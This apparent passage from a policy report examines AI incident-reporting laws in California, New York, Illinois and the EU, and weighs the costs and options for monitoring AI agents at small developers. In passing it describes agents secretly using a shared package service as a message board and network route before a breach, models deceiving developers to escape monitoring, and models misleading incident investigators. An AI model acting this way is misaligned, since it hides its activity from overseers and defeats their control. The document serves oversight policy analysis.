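The EU's definition is broader. According to the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), it covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms, including serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A serious leak of personal data might therefore qualify. The guidance does not cover incidents with systemic-risk models. The Commission has published a separate reporting template for those, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

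### When a duty to report is a duty to look

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about. In California, it must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York and Illinois, it must report within 72 hours of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, a deadline that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls considerably shorter than California's.

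When the reporting period starts may matter more than how many days it lasts. Under the New York and Illinois rule, the period starts even if staff see the evidence and fail to draw the obvious conclusion. On June 27, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a route through the network. It is doubtful that those facts were enough to suggest a critical safety incident, but if they were, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by June 30, which was 11 days before the breach began. The report would not have stopped the test, but writing it might have led someone to ask why the test was still running.

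Neither rule requires developers to look for incidents. Anthropic did not learn of its January breach until after its review in late July, so even if the breach had been reportable, the reporting deadline would not have started in those six months. Such rules can also discourage monitoring, because a developer that never reads its traces is less likely to find anything it has to report.

Large frontier developers' duty to look for failures comes indirectly from their safety plans. If a company promises in its plan to monitor every internal agent and leaves out one test, the state can fine it for breaking the plan. A company that promises only to review alerts from existing security tools has to do little more than that, so a cautious lawyer may prefer a vague plan. Illinois's auditors will have to assess the company's internal controls in detail, but they will still check compliance with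 the plan and the law's other requirements, not how many failures the monitors miss.

Lawyers expect the reporting deadlines to have some effect on detection. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to build or update a process that can detect incidents and report them in time. Smaller frontier developers have the same deadlines but, unlike larger ones, do not have to publish a safety plan, so they have no comparable duty to look for incidents.

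The EU rules come closest to requiring developers to search for incidents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* quotes the requirement that providers of systemic-risk models "keep track of, document, and report" information about serious incidents. A provider can't keep track of incidents without collecting information about them. But the article does not specify how thorough the search must be, and a company might argue that reading customer complaints is enough. The provider of an open-weight model also can't see what happens when the model runs on other people's machines.

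A law could instead require developers to publish their agents' traces, including what the engineers asked for. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants such a requirement. Outsiders could then look for failures that the developer missed. Storing traces costs a small firm little, but somebody would have to remove personal data and trade secrets before publication.

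### A small developer with millions of users

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $1.7 million at the prices assumed above. It uses the model in an agent that manages email. The agent has 3 million users, mostly on a free plan, and the company earns $40 million a year.

None of the three state laws applies to this company. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents with less powerful models, but this company is not a frontier developer. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the states, but the legal definition covers only incidents caused by frontier models.

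If the company offers its model in the EU, it has the AI Act's basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data, none of which involves monitoring. The Act also has monitoring rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but an email assistant would probably fall outside them, and most of the high-risk duties had not taken effect by late 2026. Other laws still apply. For example, data protection law can require the company to report a leak of personal data, and a customer who suffers a loss may be able to sue.

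Suppose the agent sends a private message to the wrong person once in a million sessions. With one session per user per day, this happens about 90 times a month. The company has enough traffic to find the pattern, unlike the one in the earlier example, which had 200,000 sessions a month. If this company's traces are as long as in that example, reading all of them once with Haiku 5.5 would cost $270,000 a month, or about 8% of its revenue. A random 10% sample would cost $27,000 a month and contain about nine cases on average. But no AI law in this comparison requires the company to read any of its traces.

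The table compares its duties under the state laws with those of two frontier developers once all three laws are fully in effect.

| Failure | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer | Company in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends private messages to the wrong person | No specific duty | No specific duty | None |
| Model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and raises catastrophic risk | Plan how to identify it; report it | Report it if discovered | None |
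| Loss of control of the model injures someone | Plan how to identify it; report it | Report it if discovered | None |

The company's exemption makes most sense for the second failure, because a less capable model is less likely to contribute to a catastrophe. It makes less sense for injuries, which a weaker model can also cause, especially if it has millions of users. OpenAI would also have no specific duty under the state laws to look for wrongly sent messages, so a lower threshold would not be enough to reveal every failure.

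### Models that nobody outside can use

The Hugging Face breach exposed a different gap in the EU rules, one unrelated to developer size. Providers of general-purpose models must report serious incidents. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The Next Web points out that the main model in the breach was an internal research model that OpenAI had never placed on the market, so the reporting requirement may not have covered it.

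The gap may be narrower than this suggests, because Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", which starts long before a sale. A regulator could argue that a company preparing a model for sale must address the risks of testing it. That argument is weaker for a research model the company never intends to sell. The incident might have fallen under the reporting duty because of the other model in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was on the EU market at the time and the harm was serious enough.

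A rule that applies only once a model goes on sale is poorly suited to emergent failures that appear in training and testing. OpenAI's agents started their message board during internal work, and the later breach harmed a company that was not using the model.

The state laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so they can cover a model before its release. The incident reports they require must state whether the failure involved internal use. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it may not cover an internal model that runs entirely elsewhere. Even where these laws apply, the failure must meet their narrow definition of an incident.

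### The argument over cost

Supporters of thresholds want to exempt firms with less money and less capable models. The California Legislature listed "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" among its aims. Casper and colleagues make a similar case for thresholds based on compute or cost, which a developer can estimate early and others can verify. Fixed costs support the argument, since a company with a hundredth of the revenue still pays more than a hundredth as much for a safety plan or an audit.

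Some critics argue that safety rules protect large companies from competition. In September 2026, the newsletter AI Central made this case against proposals for federal duties of care, mandatory audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies. It said that established developers can afford lawyers and compliance teams, while open-weight developers have no central organisation where an evaluator could work. The latter may be true of a loose group of volunteers, but the open-weight developers Z.ai, Mistral and DeepSeek are companies with staff and offices.

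AI Central gives no cost figures, so the ones here are invented. If a company with $500 million in revenue needed four compliance employees at $250,000 each and a $1 million outside audit, the total cost of $2 million would be 0.4% of its revenue. For a company with $20 million in revenue, the same cost would be 10%, which could well keep it out of the market.

But the state laws would not impose that cost on the second company. Even if it trained a frontier model, it would only have to file the short report on each model and any incident reports, which might take a few days of work. The $170 million cost of training would be a much larger barrier. The argument about competition is therefore weak against the three state laws, but stronger against a federal law without similar thresholds.

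OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. It passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The two companies might have supported it because it burdens competitors, or because they already published safety plans and so had less new work to do. But the bill's heavier duties fall on large companies like them, so their support is not good evidence that they wanted to keep small firms out.

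The $2 million in the example covers paperwork and the audit, but not monitoring. If the company spends $100 million a year on computing for agents that it should monitor, a 20% overhead adds $20 million, ten times as much. Whether that counts as a cost of the law depends on what the company promised in its plan. An estimate that leaves out monitoring will make the rules look cheap, but one that includes it may attribute to the law monitoring that a careful developer would do anyway. A company below the thresholds can have almost no legal costs, but detecting failures would cost it just as much.

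AI Central also objects that the proposed federal rules do not address the engineering mistakes behind the breach, such as weak sandboxes and poorly controlled tests. This is a better argument than the one about market power, and it applies to the state laws too. A company could publish a good plan and pass its audit without monitoring the test that goes wrong.

Other critics worry that exemptions will leave some failures unseen, and California's law gives them some support. The legislature found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as building the evidence for later regulation, but that evidence will come mainly from frontier developers. California's yearly incident summaries are due from January 2027, and they will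 not include an exempt developer's failures unless those failures involve a frontier model.

In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies to cover as an important early one. They also argue that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Exempt companies don't have to report incidents, so the state could wait a long time for incident reports to show a problem at one of them. To learn whether smaller developers need rules, it would have to get information in some other way, such as voluntary reports from companies or searches of public records by researchers.

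## Proposals to share the cost of detection

A developer exempt by law might still monitor its systems if someone else paid part of the cost. Developers could pool their reports of failures, or independent auditors could check their monitoring. Governments could pay for computing and testing, and companies that supply or host models could do the monitoring for their customers.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Main cost it reduces | Stage in late 2026 |
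|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled incident reports | Government or large developers, plus each firm's own time | Finding patterns and causes | Proposed |
| Independent audits | Usually the audited developer | Finding out what the monitors miss | Two California laws signed, with rules due by 2028 and 2029 |
| Public computing and testing | Taxpayers and donors | Computing power | California is still planning its computing cluster |
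| Monitoring by the provider or host | The provider, then its customers through prices | Engineering and round-the-clock cover | Partly on sale |

### Pooling incident reports

In an October 2026 memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that rules based on training compute can't account for agents, and that a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting it works in are better guides to risk. Rules based on those criteria could cover a company whose email agent serves millions of people, even if the company spent little on training.

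Suppose 1,000 companies build agents on the same model, and once in a million sessions an agent reuses a name from an earlier task. A travel company's agent books a seat for the wrong passenger, a law firm's agent writes to a former client, and a shop's agent sends a parcel to the previous customer. If each company has 200,000 sessions a month, most will see no more than one case in three months, and those that see one will attribute it to chance.

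Suppose the failure happens only after the agent has summarised its earlier work to free up space, which it does in 10% of ordinary sessions. A company with one case learns little from finding a summary in it, because any session has a 10% chance of containing one. If five companies each report a case, the chance that all five sessions would contain a summary if summaries were unrelated to the failure is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

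Analysts would not know in advance which feature matters, so they would compare many. If they compare 50 unrelated features, each present in 10% of ordinary sessions, two reports will share at least one feature by chance about 40% of the time. The probability that five reports all share a feature by chance is only about 1 in 2,000. The 1,000 companies together have about 200 failures a month, so the pool would get five reports within a month even if only 1 failure in 40 were reported to it.

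Pooling reports works only if the companies record the same features of each incident. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a report under the New York law must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. That may be enough for a near-catastrophe that officials will investigate individually. But in a pool, short descriptions of a wrong passenger and a wrong parcel would look unrelated.

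A more useful format would add the model's version, the tools the agent had and the steps before the failure. It would also include the number of sessions the company ran in that period, so that analysts could estimate how common the failure is. If reports gave the provider's request number, analysts could tell when three companies in one supply chain had reported the same incident.

Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for AI incidents, and they expect transparency efforts to be unreliable until such standards are developed. They also warn that training by reward gives models an incentive to mislead incident investigators. An incident report should therefore rely on the actions the company's software logged rather than the model's own explanation.

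Companies would need legal protection too. A report can become evidence for a customer who sues, and a trace may contain personal data that the company is not allowed to share. Matias and Zhang think that the RAISE Act already encourages some companies to avoid reporting. A law could keep pooled reports confidential, stop courts from treating them as admissions of fault, and let companies share traces after removing personal data. The law should protect only the report, because if it also protected the company's own logs, a careless company could escape liability by reporting everything.

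The pool need not be expensive. Ten analysts at $150,000 a year each would cost $1,500 a year for each of the 1,000 companies. The state could pay, or it could charge large developers, as New York will do for its own system. Matias and Zhang also want strict rules on conflicts of interest. If the large providers ran the pool, for example, they would have to decide when to announce faults in their own models.

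In late 2026, a small developer had few places to send such a report. The public AI Incident Database works mainly from published accounts, and New York's system will accept reports from anyone but only about critical safety incidents with frontier models. A wider pool would also need people to sort the reports, because the few important ones could otherwise be lost among complaints from thousands of companies. Ziosi et al. list the sorting of incident information among the choices California has to make early.

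A shared pool of failure reports would save companies much of the cost of investigating a rare failure. But the pool can include only failures that companies have noticed, so each company would still need a monitor, or at least customers who complain.

### Independent audits

An auditor can examine records that a developer would never publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security, and judge the developers' practices against relevant standards. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Higher levels require more access and cover the whole company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious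 deception by the company.

An audit can't replace continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because models, software and users' behaviour change. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. They propose combining periodic audits, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

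OpenAI's agents left their first note 60 days before the Hugging Face breach began. A yearly audit on a random date would have had a 16% chance of falling within those 60 days, and a twice-yearly audit a 33% chance. Auditors who came during that time would also have had to look inside a service for installing software packages to find the notes.

Auditors would have done better to examine OpenAI's monitoring. If an auditor had asked in June which tests ran without a chain-of-thought monitor, an accurate answer would have included ExploitGym. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use and safety decisions as well as products, so the question would have been in scope.

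A smaller developer could use an audit to find out what its monitors miss. An auditor with many clients can plant the same failures in each client's traffic and spread the cost of designing those failures among them. But the proposal by Brundage and colleagues is for developers whose systems are no more than about a year behind the most capable ones, which excludes most smaller developers.

California's two new laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, apply to auditors more widely. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. An auditor may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

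The other law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit. Auditors must report what they did not assess and where the evidence had gaps, which should make it harder for a company to present a narrow check as a full one. They cannot evaluate systems they designed or operated, so a company that buys its monitoring from a specialist would need a second firm to audit that monitoring.

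Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses controls a company needs to comply with state law. A company exempt from the frontier laws has no duty under them to monitor anything, so an audit of its monitoring might not qualify. If it didn't, the company could still buy the audit, but the auditor would not have to register or follow the new independence rules for that work.

Few small companies could afford a large audit. The $1 million audit assumed earlier would cost more than the roughly $600,000 a year the small company spends to run its agent. A smaller audit, with two people working for two weeks at $200 an hour, would cost $32,000, about the same as having Haiku 5.5 score every message for a year. If the company can pay for only one, it should usually choose the monitor, because without one an audit would mostly find that monitoring was missing.

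Registration will add to the price of an audit. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run the programme, but this was for an earlier version of the bill, so the final cost may differ. If fees had to raise $5 million a year and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year, or $5,000 per audit if it did 20 audits a year.

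Auditors are also scarce. In *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". These groups were opposing AB 1405, but Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, also consider the shortage urgent. The committee also describes a draft federal bill that would make large frontier developers hire a licensed auditor twice a year. If it passed before the supply of auditors grew, smaller developers would have to compete with OpenAI for the same few auditors.

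An auditor paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the auditor may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues call for other ways to pay auditors. According to the committee, Anthropic has proposed government money or a pooled fund, which would let auditors work without depending on any one developer. A fund could also subsidise audits of small companies, although Anthropic's proposal concerns advanced systems.

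One risk is that a company will buy an audit mainly for legal protection. Under SB 813, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. This could help a small company show that it took care, but it could also lead the company to buy the cheapest audit a court would recognise instead of a monitor that might have prevented the harm.

### Public computing, grants and testing

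California's planned computing cluster, CalCompute, could in principle support monitoring. Under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a 14-member consortium is to design a cluster that advances safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI by supporting research in the public interest and widening access to computing. The consortium is also to recommend how the state should choose users and projects, so a small company can't yet know whether it could apply or would be allowed to use the cluster to check a commercial product.

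The consortium must report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and is then dissolved. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the consortium was still preparing its assessment of the state's computing resources, and describes the aim as better access for public institutions. The consortium's ongoing work suggests that the legislature has funded the planning, but the cluster still needs funding. The statute would allow private donations for the cluster if the University of California hosts it.

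The United Kingdom has gone further with public computing, though not to share the cost of detecting AI failures. ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research* reports a £76 million investment in four university centres, which covers equipment and expert support until 2031. The centres are intended for researchers, from climate scientists to AI specialists.

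Even with free access to such a cluster, a small developer would still pay most of its costs. The small company can have Haiku 5.5 read every trace once for $600 a month, while keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock costs $36,000 a month. A shared research cluster is also poorly suited to live monitoring, because a live monitor has to answer within seconds and may need to read customers' private data. The cluster would be more useful for work that can wait, such as training a probe, simulating sessions or replaying old traces to measure a miss rate.

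CalCompute must also include staff who train and support its users, and they might help a small company more than the chips would. If one engineer helped 50 companies set up logging and a way to stop a run, each would avoid part of a fixed cost.

Grants could pay for people or for resources that many developers could share. If a government spent $500,000 on a set of labelled agent sessions and 1,000 developers used it, the cost would be $500 per developer, far less than each would pay to have experts label its own sessions. The shared set would cover only known failures. Developers that trained their monitors on it could no longer use it to measure what those monitors miss, so the funder would have to keep some of it secret and replace it regularly.

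Grants for monitoring can also end up funding other work. If a company already spends $10,000 a month on monitoring and receives a grant of that size, it can move its own money to product development and monitor no more than before. A funder could require proof that coverage had grown, such as the share of sessions checked before and after the grant, but this would add paperwork for small companies.

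Testing by government institutes costs developers little, but the UK AI Security Institute concentrates on frontier models. A small company benefits if the institute finds a fault in the model it uses, but the company learns nothing about the tools, memory and customer data that it has added. An institute could not easily test every company's product. A team that spent one week on each of 1,000 products would need about 19 years, and most of the products would have changed before the team finished.

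### Monitoring by the provider or host

The company that runs a model already has the records and internal states that its customers lack. Like a monitoring specialist, it can spread fixed costs over many customers. At the wage assumed earlier, keeping 20 people on duty at all hours would cost a provider with 10,000 small customers $72 a month per customer.

The cost of reviewing alarms, however, grows with the number of customers. If each of those customers has 200,000 sessions a month and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the provider gets 2 million false alarms a month. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 1,000 full-time reviewers and cost about $830 per customer, as much as each customer would pay to review its own. The provider could use automated investigators to clear most of the alarms, or pause the session and ask the customer to decide.

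Asking the customer is often better, because the provider can't tell a correct refund from a mistaken one without the customer's rules and records. But the provider doesn't need those to recognise an agent that searches for passwords it was never given or disguises one command as another. A sensible division would be for the provider to look for behaviour that is suspicious in almost any product, while the customer checks names, prices and other facts that only it knows.

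Once a customer passes on a complaint, the provider could search other customers' traffic for the same failure. For failures in the provider's own model, this would do much of what an incident pool would do, with better data and without waiting for 1,000 companies to write reports. A pool would still be needed for failures that occur across several providers' models.

Some customers won't agree to this. A hospital or law firm may have chosen a provider because it keeps no records. If a random fifth of customers opted out, the provider would still have 160 of 200 monthly failures to study. The loss would be much greater if every hospital opted out, because nobody would see a failure that occurs only with medical records. Probes are a partial compromise because the provider can run one during the session and store only the score. An alarm would then show that something looked wrong but not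 what happened, so the hospital would have to keep its own trace to investigate.

The conflict of interest is harder to remove. A provider that finds a fault in its model may owe customers refunds or lose them to a competitor, so it has a reason to blame the customer's instructions. It could also use what it learns from the traces to build a product that competes with the customer's. A contract could require the provider to report faults within a fixed time and use the records only for monitoring. Customers can't verify that the provider keeps either promise, but an independent auditor could check, and the provider could pay for one audit that serves all 10,000 customers.

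Companies that share a monitor also share its blind spots. Suppose five companies each encounter the same failure and use separate monitors that each miss 30% of such cases. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. If the five rely on one provider's monitor and it can't recognise the failure, they will all miss it. Each customer could reduce this risk for a few hundred dollars a month by also running its own monitor, ideally built on a model from a company other than the provider.

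Parts of such a service already exist. OpenAI's Auto-review checks risky actions, and Anthropic's classifiers screen for weapons questions. For the small company, monitoring would add $400 a month if the overhead matched the estimate for Anthropic's classifiers, or $10,000 if it were like OpenAI's. Many customers might turn the service off if a provider passed on the higher amount.

Companies that host open-weight models face even more pressure on price. A host that monitors every customer at its own expense may lose business, because customers can move the same model to a cheaper host that doesn't monitor at all. It could sell monitoring as an option, but the customers least worried about failures would be the least likely to buy it. Matias and Zhang's proposal to extend incident reporting along the supply chain would put some pressure on every host at once, but a duty to report incidents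 would not require a host to look for them.
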